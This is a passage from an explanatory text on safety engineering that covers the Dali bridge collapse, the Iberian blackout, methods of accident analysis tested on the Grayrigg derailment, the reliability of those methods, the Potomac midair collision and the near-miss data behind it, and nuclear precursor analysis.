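**The fuel pump.** Two generators were running, both on fuel from a flushing pump, which the builder had intended for cleaning out pipes. Unlike the proper fuel pumps, it had no backup and did not restart automatically after a blackout. When the first blackout stopped it, the generators ran short of fuel, and about a minute after power returned, the automatic control system disconnected them. The system had started a third generator, but not in time to prevent the second blackout. An engineer had to go down two decks to restart the pump.

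The crew had relied on the flushing pump for at least seven months. They believed the proper system contained fuel that was illegal in some waters, and perhaps bacteria, and that cleaning it would take days. The pump had already caused one of the blackouts in port by failing to restart. Synergy, which operated the ship, was in contact with the crew every day and inspected the ship twice a year, but its managers told the NTSB that they did not know about the pump.

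American prosecutors dispute part of this. In May 2026 they charged two Synergy companies and a former technical superintendent, Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, with offences including obstructing the NTSB. The Justice Department says Nair falsely denied knowing about the pump. The companies pleaded not guilty in July, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026). AP (2026) reports that the trial is due in October 2027. As part of an agreement that defers his prosecution, the ship's chief engineer has admitted that he did not report the pump to the Coast Guard, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

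The indictment also alleges that with the proper pumps the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge. The NTSB says only that the proper pumps would probably have prevented the second blackout, but the engine had already shut down and the crew still had to restart it. Its statement of probable cause names the loose wire and doesn't mention the pump. *US DOJ files criminal charges in deadly Dali accident, Baltimore bridge collapse* reports that Synergy says the prosecution's case "runs contrary to the conclusions" of the NTSB. That is fair regarding the cause of the first blackout, but the NTSB also called the use of the pump inappropriate and Synergy's oversight inadequate, so its report doesn't clear the company. The NTSB did not say whether the crew could have restarted the engine soon enough if the power had stayed on.

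As the Dali approached the pier, the pilots tried the rudder, the anchor and the bow thruster, a propeller that pushes the front of the ship sideways. The thruster had no power, and the ship was going too fast for it to have helped. Two tugs had left the ship about 17 minutes before the first blackout, as was usual, and the one that answered the pilot's call needed 16 minutes to get back. A tug that stayed until the ship had passed the bridge might have helped, though an ordinary harbour tug is at risk beside a large ship at speed.

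The last physical barrier, the protection around the pier, was far too weak. A container ship had hit the bridge in 1980 and done only minor damage, but the Dali was ten times its size and struck with more than four times the sideways force the pier could withstand. Stronger protection would have saved the bridge whatever had gone wrong on board, but the bridge's owner had never done the recommended calculation that would have shown it was needed.

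The pilot's warning call saved lives because police were already at both ends of the bridge for the roadworks, and they stopped all traffic 48 seconds before the impact. Without the roadworks, nobody would have been there to stop the cars, and the bridge had no automatic warning signs.

Nobody warned the seven road workers, who were on a break in their vehicles, or the inspector with them. The inspector had exchanged telephone numbers with the police, but they did not call him. One officer planned to drive out to the crew as soon as a colleague relieved him. The NTSB says that the workers may have had time to escape if they had been told when the police were. A warning then would have come 89 seconds before the collapse. The vehicles farthest from safety had about 890 metres to go, so they would have had to average 36 kilometres an hour from the instant of the call, and more if the drivers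 took time to react, which was possible but left little margin. Nearly two minutes had passed between the pilot's call and the order to the police, and a radio link from the pilots' dispatcher straight to the crew could have given the workers most of that time too.

The Dali accident fits only half of Perrow's theory. The coupling was extremely tight, and a device meant to protect the engine helped to disable the ship. But the interactions were not especially hard to understand. An engineer with the wiring diagrams could have predicted that a low-voltage blackout would stop the steering and the engine, and the electrician understood what had failed within a minute. High-reliability theorists would point to the pump, because a well-run company should have noticed seven months of improper use. They would have less to say about the wire, which even a careful crew could easily have missed.

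### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated the blackout and published its final report in 2026. The blackout was the first known in Europe in which rising voltage drove the cascade of failures.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which power stations can supply to raise the voltage or absorb to lower it. In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines, among other measures. These steps also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

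Then power plants began to disconnect, some because their own protection detected too high a voltage. Many had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and pushed other plants towards their limits. In the branching model, r had risen above 1. Automatic defences cut off customers to balance the lost generation, as designed, but taking load off the lines tends to raise the voltage even more. The whole system collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation.

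The cascade began from a weakness that most Spanish solar and wind plants shared. They had to keep a fixed ratio between the power they generated and the reactive power they absorbed, so they did not adjust their absorption when the voltage rose. Operators relied on conventional power stations to control the voltage, but some of these absorbed less reactive power than expected. Spain also allowed a higher voltage on its main grid than most European countries do, which left little margin before plants disconnected.

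The panel attributed the blackout to several interacting factors. The Spanish grid operator and the power companies blamed each other, and much of the public argument was about whether solar power was the cause. Solar plants were part of the cascade, but the rules had kept many of them from helping to control the voltage, which modern equipment can do. In June 2025 the Spanish regulator approved rules that allow them to help.

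The blackout fits Perrow's theory better than the Dali accident does. The operators' remedy for one problem made another worse, and once the plants began to disconnect, people had no time to intervene. The blackout is weaker evidence for his claim that such accidents are unavoidable, because engineers already knew how to control voltage with solar plants, and Spain had been slow to allow it.

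## Methods for mapping causes across a whole system

The Iberian blackout involved Spanish rules, the decisions of grid operators and the settings of many power plants. Investigators have several methods for tracking causes at such different levels. A train derailment in the north of England shows how the methods differ.

On 23 February 2007 a train from London to Glasgow derailed near Grayrigg, in Cumbria, at the permitted speed of 95 mph (153 km/h). All nine carriages came off the track. One passenger died, and 28 passengers and two crew members were seriously injured, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 20/2008* (2008).

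The train had reached a set of points, where two movable rails guide trains onto one track or another. Four bars hold the movable rails the right distance apart. The nuts on one bar had worked loose and its joint had failed. The gap between a movable rail and the fixed rail beside it was also too wide, so the wheels of passing trains kept hitting the other movable rail, and the blows broke the remaining bars. With nothing holding it in place, that rail shifted and the train derailed.

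An inspection five days earlier should have revealed the damage. The local track section manager had volunteered to do it along with their own inspection, because staff were short and winter daylight limited time on the track. The manager forgot to check the points, and nobody noticed at a review meeting the next day. The records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, did not fully understand how to maintain such points and had no clear standard for dealing with loose fasteners.

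Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the Grayrigg derailment with three methods. One researcher applied a version of the Swiss cheese model and then STAMP, while the other drew an AcciMap. Both worked from the official report, then checked each other's results and discussed their disagreements. They did not use HFACS or FRAM, so how those methods would handle Grayrigg is partly guesswork.

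### The Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are that barrier's weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by front-line staff, such as forgetting to check the points. Others are conditions that managers or designers created long before, such as a policy that leaves inspectors too little time on the track.

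To apply the model, an investigator names the hazard, lists the barriers that should have contained it, finds the hole in each, and asks what in the organisation caused it. At Grayrigg, the barriers included the design of the joints, the routine inspections and the review meeting.

The picture explains well why a weakness can last for years without an accident. Engineering X's *Bexley train crash* applies it to a freight train that derailed on poorly maintained track while overloaded and going too fast. Many trains had crossed the same track safely, some of them probably overloaded or speeding, but in this case all three faults coincided.

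But the picture doesn't show how the holes are connected. Network Rail's poor understanding of points weakened its maintenance standards, its inspections and its measurement of risk. These failures had a common cause, but showing them as holes in separate slices makes them look like bad luck. Critics, including the safety researchers Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and Nancy Leveson, also say that the model reduces an accident to a simple sequence. In a 2006 reply co-written with Hollnagel, Reason said that he had meant several factors coming together, not a sequence, and that he had never intended the model as a detailed method of analysis.

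The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has built a working method on Reason's idea. Its investigators sort their findings into five levels: accident events, individual actions, local conditions, risk controls and organisational influences. They then chart the findings as boxes connected by arrows. Underwood and Waterson added a sixth level for the regulator. Their chart of Grayrigg has few individual actions but many local conditions and weak risk controls, and many of those weak controls lead back to Network Rail's approach to maintenance.

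### HFACS

The researchers Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's model into a coding scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has 19 categories on four levels.

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error, decision error, perceptual error, routine violation, exceptional violation |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment, technological environment, mental state, physiological state, physical or mental limitations, communication and coordination, fitness for duty |
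| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, inappropriate planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violation |
| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, organisational process |

Analysts usually apply HFACS after an investigation. For each causal factor in the report, they choose a level and then a category. Forgetting the points at Grayrigg would probably be a skill-based error, because it was a lapse during routine work. The plan to combine two inspections is harder to place, because the track section manager was both an inspector and a supervisor. It could be a decision error by an inspector or an inappropriate operation planned by a supervisor.

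With fixed categories, a railway or an air force can count each type of failure over hundreds of accidents and see, for example, whether failures of supervision are becoming more common. But HFACS covers only human factors, so it has no category for a nut that works loose. Its highest level is the organisation, so it also leaves out regulators and governments.

### AcciMap

Rasmussen argued that investigators stop looking for causes for practical reasons, and he designed a chart, the AcciMap, that encourages them to look further up the system. He thought that many people at all levels of a system create the conditions for an accident over time through their normal work. The chart therefore has six levels, and an empty level reminds the analyst to look for causes there.

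| Level | Example from Grayrigg |
|---|---|
| Government | Nothing in the official report |
| Regulators and associations | Oversight of Network Rail, which made little difference |
| Company management | The approach to maintenance and risk assessment |
| Technical and operational management | Track access rules that left little time for inspections |
| Physical processes and people's actions | Nuts work loose, staff reuse old fasteners, the manager forgets the points |
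| Equipment and surroundings | Short winter daylight |

The analyst starts with the critical event, here the train running over the failed points, and works backwards through what physically happened and what people did. These go on the level of processes and actions. Next, the analyst looks for the higher-level decisions that shaped those actions, writes each one in a box on its level, and draws arrows from causes to consequences. Each line of inquiry stops at a condition that needs no further explanation, such as the length of a winter day.

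An arrow from the track access rules to the missed inspection shows that somebody in an office affected what happened on the track, but it doesn't show why the rules seemed reasonable to the people who wrote them, or whether anyone told those people that inspectors were short of time. Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung designed two further diagrams that can help, one showing who was responsible for managing the risk and the other showing how those people communicated.

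### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP, accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe. The people, organisations and machines that enforce those limits form a **control structure**, in which instructions go down and feedback comes up. Each controller needs an accurate picture, or process model, of what it controls. For example, a manager who wrongly believes that someone has inspected a set of railway points won't send anyone to look at them.

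CAST is the procedure for analysing an accident with STAMP. (A related procedure, STPA, applies the same ideas before anything has gone wrong.) CAST has nine steps, which analysts don't have to take in order:

1. Name the system and the hazard. For Grayrigg, these were the UK railway and a derailment caused by failed points.
2. State the safety constraints. The parts of the points had to work within their design limits, and maintenance had to correct any defects.
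3. Draw the control structure, with each controller's duties, instructions and feedback.
4. List the events that led to the accident.
5. Work out what failed physically.
6. Move up the control structure. For each controller, establish what it should have done, what it did, and why that made sense at the time.
7. Look for problems of coordination and communication among the controllers.
8. Find out how the system changed over the years.
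9. Write recommendations.

The sixth step takes the most work. The track section manager was responsible for the inspection and didn't complete it. Combining it with another inspection made sense, because track time and staff were scarce. After someone marked the inspection as complete, anyone who checked the records had reason to think the points were sound. Higher up, Network Rail underestimated the risk from the bars. Staff under-reported faults, nobody inspected the equipment independently, and the company's computer systems made reported faults hard to analyse. Managers therefore received little information that could have corrected their view.

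A Swiss cheese analysis of the same facts might list poor supervision, poor reporting and poor risk assessment as three separate holes. In a CAST analysis, they form a loop. Little bad news reached the managers, so they thought the risk was low and had little reason to look for bad news. Independent inspections of the equipment would break that loop, but telling local managers to be more careful would not.

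Underwood and Waterson pointed out in their STAMP analysis that nobody had trained the maintenance teams in the correct gap between the movable and fixed rails, and that the signalling system could not detect that the points had failed.

### FRAM

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, begins his analysis with normal work. He argues that people succeed and fail in the same way, by adjusting what they do to the time, staff and information available. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally several reinforce one another, which he calls functional resonance. An accident can then follow even though nobody did anything unusual.

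In his Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst first lists the functions in a system, meaning the things that people or machines do, such as "inspect the points". For each function, he or she writes down six aspects:

- the input that starts it
- the output it produces
- the preconditions that must hold
- the resources it needs
- the controls that guide it, such as a written standard
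- the time available.

The output of one function is often an input to, or a precondition for, another. An inspection report, for example, is an input to "plan repairs". The analyst links the functions in this way and finds out how each output varies in practice. A report can be late, incomplete or missing. The analyst then looks for places where these ordinary variations could combine, and for ways to reduce or absorb them.

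Inspecting the points at Grayrigg required track access, staff, daylight and a clear standard, and all were lacking to some degree. Combining two inspections was a sensible adjustment. A FRAM analyst would ask how often local staff did this and how they usually made sure they left nothing out. If they had done it dozens of times without trouble, a ban might only lead to fewer inspections, and it would be better to give inspectors a list of the points they have yet to check.

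This information takes a lot of work to collect. Accident reports mostly cover the day of the accident and contain little about ordinary weeks, so the analyst has to watch people work or interview them about days when nothing went wrong. FRAM also gives less guidance than CAST on who should have prevented the accident, which can make it harder to address recommendations to anyone in particular.

### What the Grayrigg comparison found

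All three analyses by Underwood and Waterson traced causes to Network Rail's management of maintenance. This agreement is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because all three used the same investigation report. None could reveal a fact that the investigators had not recorded.

The three methods revealed different gaps in the accident report. The AcciMap had nothing on its government level. The STAMP analysis had to treat Network Rail's higher management as one unit, because the report often did not identify which part of the company had made a decision. It also could not establish whether the company's reorganisations since 2002 had raised the risk of an accident. The ATSB chart was easier to complete, but only because the method requires less information about how an organisation works. An investigator using it may not notice that a manager lacked feedback.

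STAMP took about twice as long as either of the other methods. The same person did the STAMP and ATSB analyses, so that comparison is fairly direct, but a different person drew the AcciMap. The researchers expected that an AcciMap with Rasmussen and Svedung's two extra diagrams would take about as long as STAMP. In a live investigation, collecting the extra evidence would probably take more effort than the analysis, and investigators might find that nobody had kept it.

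The ATSB chart and the AcciMap each fit on one page, while the STAMP results filled several documents, some of them mostly text. This difference matters when investigators explain their findings to a railway's board or to the families of victims.

### Do analysts agree with one another?

If two competent people apply a method to the same accident and reach different results, the recommendations will depend on who did the analysis. Most of the evidence on whether analysts agree concerns HFACS.

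Ergai (2013) tested the original 19 categories in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* by having 125 people sort 95 causal factors from real accident reports. She measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 if people agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories.

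Agreement among coders was 0.82 for the physical environment but only 0.46 for decision errors. For one factor, 36% of the coders chose "failure to correct a known problem", 34% chose "inadequate supervision" and most of the rest chose one of two other categories. If an organisation's count of decision errors changes from year to year, part of the change may be due to having different coders.

The conditions favoured HFACS. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) report, in a journal article with the same title, that the coders had just attended two-day training workshops and that the list contained five factors for each category. The coders also didn't have to find the factors themselves, although finding them is a large part of an investigator's work.

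Results were worse when people had to decide what the causes were. The US Department of Defense uses a version of HFACS with 147 additional, more detailed codes. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, asked 22 trained military officers to apply this version to an interview about a dangerous aviation incident. The overall score was a respectable 0.75 on a similar scale, but only 22.5% of the codes that anyone chose as a cause were chosen by at least half the officers.

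The two figures can differ so much because analysts can easily agree on what did not happen. If two analysts each choose five of the 147 codes and have none in common, they still agree that 137 codes don't apply, although they disagree about every cause.

Working in teams did not solve the problem of inconsistent coding. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 aviation safety students into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two military accidents. On average, at least half the groups agreed on only 14.6% of the chosen codes.

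In a letter from the US Air Force's safety centre, Burnham (2017) wrote that the service had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System was unreliable. He was criticising *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, in which Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham objected that eight of the 14 had not specifically examined reliability, and that the review counted three unfavourable studies as favourable. Shappell replied that the Defense Department had itself added the military version's 147 codes, and should have reduced their number instead of giving up the framework.

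Shappell is right that these results don't show the original 19 categories are as unreliable as the 147 codes. But two of the review's three authors created HFACS, and Shappell was also one of Ergai's advisers, so independent tests of the original version would be welcome. The lesson from the military studies is that finer categories give an organisation more detail but make coders less likely to agree.

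The samples for AcciMap and CAST are smaller. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes workshops in Australia at which 30 safety practitioners analysed a 2018 collision in Arizona, in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They applied AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. The researchers measured how closely ten of the more experienced participants agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.8 is acceptable. The median was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap.

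The links between factors, drawn as arrows, make an AcciMap more than a list, but they were its least reliable part. When participants repeated the analysis, on average only 36% of the links they drew had also been in their first version. They were fairly consistent in placing factors on the same level again, at 76%. In a separate study of AcciMap in health care, three teams drew 15, 21 and 31 links for the same case.

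The design of the test may partly explain CAST's lead in the Australian study. The researchers gave participants a finished control structure and 17 factors to place in it, whereas the AcciMap tasks had 37 factors, which participants could connect almost any way they liked. Participants would probably have agreed less if they had drawn their own control structures. They had only a day's training, divided among three methods, and an hour for each analysis.

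In *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018) avoided artificial conditions by comparing published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry. The causal factors in two STAMP studies overlapped by 65%, and those in two AcciMap studies by 38%. Between the methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. The 8% figure overstates the disagreement, because an AcciMap contains decisions and events while a STAMP analysis contains failures of control, so the same fact can look different in each. With only two studies per method, one unusually careful author could also change the result considerably.

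None of these studies tested FRAM. Even a reliable method can be wrong, because analysts with the same training can all overlook the same thing. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues therefore compared practitioners' analyses with those of experts in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* The match was weak to moderate for AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, although the experts may also have been wrong.

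### Simple models or thorough ones

Many practitioners prefer simpler models. Investigators work under commercial and legal pressure, and a late finding may not help anyone. They need categories they can count across many accidents, and charts that people in the industry can understand without training in systems theory. Consultants may also hesitate to try an unfamiliar method on a client's accident. The ATSB has found that its charts help investigators keep track of an inquiry and explain complicated accidents to the industry.

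Systems researchers reply that investigators tend to find what they look for, which depends on their method, and can't later chart evidence they never collected. They also argue that a sequence of failures draws attention to the last person in it. At Grayrigg that would be the manager who forgot to inspect the points, although the nuts would have worked loose whoever was on duty.

Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model is still useful, provided that investigators apply it through a proper method and understand systems thinking. They thought the ATSB version might suit practitioners better and STAMP might suit researchers, who have more time. This is sensible, but an investigator can also combine the two approaches by drawing an ATSB chart and then, for the few decisions that mattered most, using the sixth step of CAST to establish what the people responsible knew and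 why they acted as they did. For Grayrigg, that would have meant looking more closely at perhaps three or four people or departments.

There is very little evidence that any of these methods leads to fewer accidents than another. The studies measured agreement, overlap, time or the range of recommendations, and none counted later accidents. Filho and colleagues found that the STAMP analyses of the Sewol produced a wider range of recommendations than the AcciMaps did, but a wider range helps only if people act on the recommendations and the changes work.

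A direct test would be difficult because researchers would have to assign methods to investigators at random, follow the recommendations for years, and account for other changes in the meantime. Fatal train derailments are far too rare for this. A test might be possible with frequent minor events, such as injuries in warehouses or medication errors in hospitals, where a large organisation could use one method at half its sites and another at the rest. Even then, the result might not apply to accidents as rare and complicated as the one at Grayrigg.

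## Whether near misses predict accidents

Fatal accidents are usually too rare for an organisation to learn much by counting them. Near misses are more common, so safety staff count those and hope to predict where the next accident will happen. The collision near Washington in January 2025 is a good test of this idea, because several organisations had recorded near misses there for years.

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path on the FAA's helicopter charts that ran along the river and crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the eastern bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have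 been about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter had probably shown the crew a height about 100 feet too low, because small errors allowed by its design can add up. The gap between the two flight paths was therefore smaller than the possible error of the altimeter that helicopter pilots used to maintain it. Anyone could have worked this out from a chart and the altimeter's specifications, without waiting for a near miss.

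There had been plenty of near misses, though. The NTSB gathered these counts after the accident:

| What the records counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Less than 600 feet apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | Same | 210 |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | Same | 85 |
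| Helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an aeroplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

Newspapers often quoted the 15,214, but most of these events were probably not near misses. A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, and the rules let aircraft pass much closer if a pilot could see the other aircraft and promised to keep clear of it. The radar data don't show when pilots were doing this. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. They were about 1 in 11,000 of the 944,179 airline take-offs and landings in the period, or 0.009%. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, apparently by mistake.)

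In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the airport's controllers formed a working group on helicopters after a near miss in which the aircraft came within 200 feet of each other. The group asked the FAA to move Route 4 east, over a motorway, and repeated the request in later years. One member remembered hearing that the route had to stay where it was for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB could not find any record of the requests or a reply.

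The group later proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one at the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA's charting office refused because it used the word only for places on the ground, such as taxiways.

In January 2026 the NTSB adopted a statement of probable cause for the collision between a PSA Airlines jet and an Army helicopter. The NTSB first faulted the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, not regularly reviewing routes and data, and not acting on recommendations. It also faulted the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid one another. Later in the statement, it cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter errors. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military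 Helicopter* lists poor sharing and analysis of data as a contributing factor.

### Why the data produced no forecast

Nobody had combined the records. The FAA had radar data that showed helicopters flying too high and too close to airliners, but had not checked the data for either problem. The airline, PSA, had its pilots' reports but no access to the radar analyses. The Army didn't collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, didn't ask for the FAA's data, and had no reports of near misses around the airport. Its pilots often didn't know they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because nobody told them.

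The most obvious indicator, how often airliners' collision-avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft is too close, was also misleading. The systems don't give these instructions below 900 feet, where they would produce too many false alarms, and the crossing with Route 4 near Reagan was well below that height. A milder warning does work lower down, but about half of the airliners using Reagan didn't record it. Pilots near Reagan received instructions to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. The airport ranked 114th of 257 on this measure, so an analyst looking for the most dangerous airports would probably have started elsewhere.

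The FAA also had software that searched radar data for risky encounters and sent them to reviewers. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that these reviews were subjective and mostly concerned compliance with the rules. If a helicopter pilot had reported seeing the airliner, the two aircraft could pass very close without anyone breaking a rule.

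Even so, the FAA could have made a rough forecast. The two aircraft would touch if their centres passed within about 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. Suppose that in the 85 closest encounters they passed at random distances, up to 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. The chance of a collision per encounter is then 65/1,500 × 20/200, or about 1 in 230. With 85 encounters in 39 months, this means about one collision every nine years. The true risk was lower, because pilots who see another aircraft steer away from it. But even if they avoided nine out of ten of these collisions, there would still be one about every 90 years at a single airport. That risk is a good reason to move a helicopter route.

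Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. The FAA oversees hundreds of airports, and some of them probably have equally alarming numbers and will never have a collision. Still, "there clearly were indicators," Homendy said in March 2025, according to Flight International. Nobody could have predicted the date, but the controllers did predict the place, without needing the 15,214 radar records.

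That month the NTSB (2025) called the arrangement "an intolerable risk" and asked the FAA to keep helicopters off that part of the route whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later the FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of them. The database would let people outside the FAA look for other routes with similar risks, though they would still have to persuade the FAA to move those routes.

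### How nuclear regulators calculate a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) routinely calculates probabilities from near misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The programme looks for **precursors**, which are events or conditions that contain part of a sequence leading to reactor core damage.

The programme began in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. That accident had a close precursor in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio. In both events the same kind of valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes its operators realised what had happened and closed another valve. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage a core, but the operators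 at Three Mile Island never received the warning.

To analyse a precursor, NRC staff enter what happened into a computer model of the power station. They treat the equipment that failed as failed, but give the equipment that worked its usual chance of failing, because it might have failed on another day. The model then calculates the probability that the same event would have led to core damage.

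The programme uses two measures. If something happens to the reactor, such as a loss of power from the grid, staff calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault is a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million. The threshold for events is often higher. It equals the probability of core damage at that station after a lasting loss of both the normal water supply and the condenser that carries away heat, which excludes routine shutdowns. The NRC calls an event or fault "significant" if the probability or increase is at least one in a thousand.

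In 2024 an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick station in New York leaked oil because a gasket had failed. Its list of precursors, as the NRC published it, gives the fault a duration of 195 days. A simplified station with two generators and invented probabilities shows how such a calculation works:

1. The station loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year on average, so the expected number of losses in 195 days is 0.016.
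2. With one generator broken, the station depends on the other, which fails 5% of the time.
3. If both are out, operators restore power or cool the core in some other way 99% of the time.
4. The probability of core damage during the 195 days is 0.016 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 8 in a million.
5. If both generators had been in order, both would have had to fail. With a beta factor of 10%, the chance of this is about 0.7%, which gives a probability of core damage of 1.1 in a million.
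6. The fault therefore added about 7 in a million, which is above the threshold.

With these figures, the same fault would have stayed below the threshold if someone had found it within four weeks. If the grid had failed while the generator was broken, the first step would already have happened, so the probability of core damage would be 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. That event would have been much closer to an accident than the broken generator alone.

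The NRC graded the real FitzPatrick fault "white", a category for increases in risk of roughly 1 to 10 in a million. A few events have come much closer to core damage. In August 2020 a windstorm cut off the Duane Arnold station in Iowa from the grid, and the NRC put the probability of core damage at about 8 in 10,000, just below its threshold for a significant precursor. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage from that fault and related problems at 6 in 1,000.

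This method has an advantage over counting because it weights events by how much they add to the risk. In 2024 the NRC screened 165 event reports and set aside 141 as too minor, leaving 24 to analyse. A count would give all 165 the same weight, even though a single event like the one at Duane Arnold adds more to the risk than a hundred like the one at FitzPatrick.

The probabilities are still only as accurate as the model. A model that leaves out a flood that disables every generator will underestimate the danger of keeping them all in one basement, as they mostly were at Fukushima in 2011. The method also needs a detailed model of how the barriers depend on one another. Nuclear engineers have spent decades building such models for about a hundred similar reactors. There was no comparable model of the traffic around Reagan, although a crude one, like the calculation with the 85 encounters,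 would have been much better than none.

### What a clean record proves

A manager who has had no accidents can infer only an upper limit on the risk. By the **rule of three**, if there have been no accidents in n independent trials, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial has a probability p of an accident, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

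(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

In the 39 months to the end of 2024, Reagan had 944,179 airline take-offs and landings without a collision. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 3 in 944,179, or about 1 in 315,000, which is almost one collision a year at the airport's level of traffic. The FAA first published the helicopter chart in 1986, and 39 years without a collision lower the upper limit to 3/39 a year. One collision every 13 years is still far too many for an airport.

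What counts as a trial also matters. Most landings at Reagan involved no helicopter, so they give no evidence about how often an encounter with one ends in a collision. If only the 85 closest encounters count, the record allows a collision rate of up to 3/85, or about 1 in 28 encounters. Both counts allow the same number of collisions a year, but a manager would probably feel much safer hearing "none in 944,179" than "none in 85".

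The rule assumes that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next, and it most often fails because the risk changes. Traffic at Reagan National increased over the years, the mix of aircraft changed, and controllers got used to sending some arrivals to runway 33 to make room for departures. Landings in 1990 are therefore weak evidence about the risk in 2025.

The space shuttle Challenger is an extreme case. It broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Even if conditions had never changed, 24 successful flights would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 8. But the air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. Rubber seals work badly when cold, so the earlier flights provided almost no evidence about how they would perform that day.

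The count has to start again after an important change, such as a new aircraft, a new schedule or a new AI model in an existing agent. But engineers rarely throw away all their old data, because much of the system is usually unchanged. They have to judge how much of the old record still applies, and the rule doesn't cover that judgment.

Near misses can help predict accidents because they show how close some successes came to failure. All 24 earlier shuttle flights succeeded, but on several of them hot gas damaged the seals without burning all the way through. Engineers could see this danger by inspecting the seals, but not by counting successful flights.

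### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many companies concluded from these ratios that they could prevent disasters by reducing minor injuries.

This belief combines two claims, that the ratio is roughly constant and that small and large accidents have the same causes. The evidence for a constant ratio is weak. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his numbers. In 1969, after studying about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies, Frank Bird found a different ratio of 10 minor injuries for each serious one. The ratio must depend on the work, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill someone than a cut from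 a kitchen knife.

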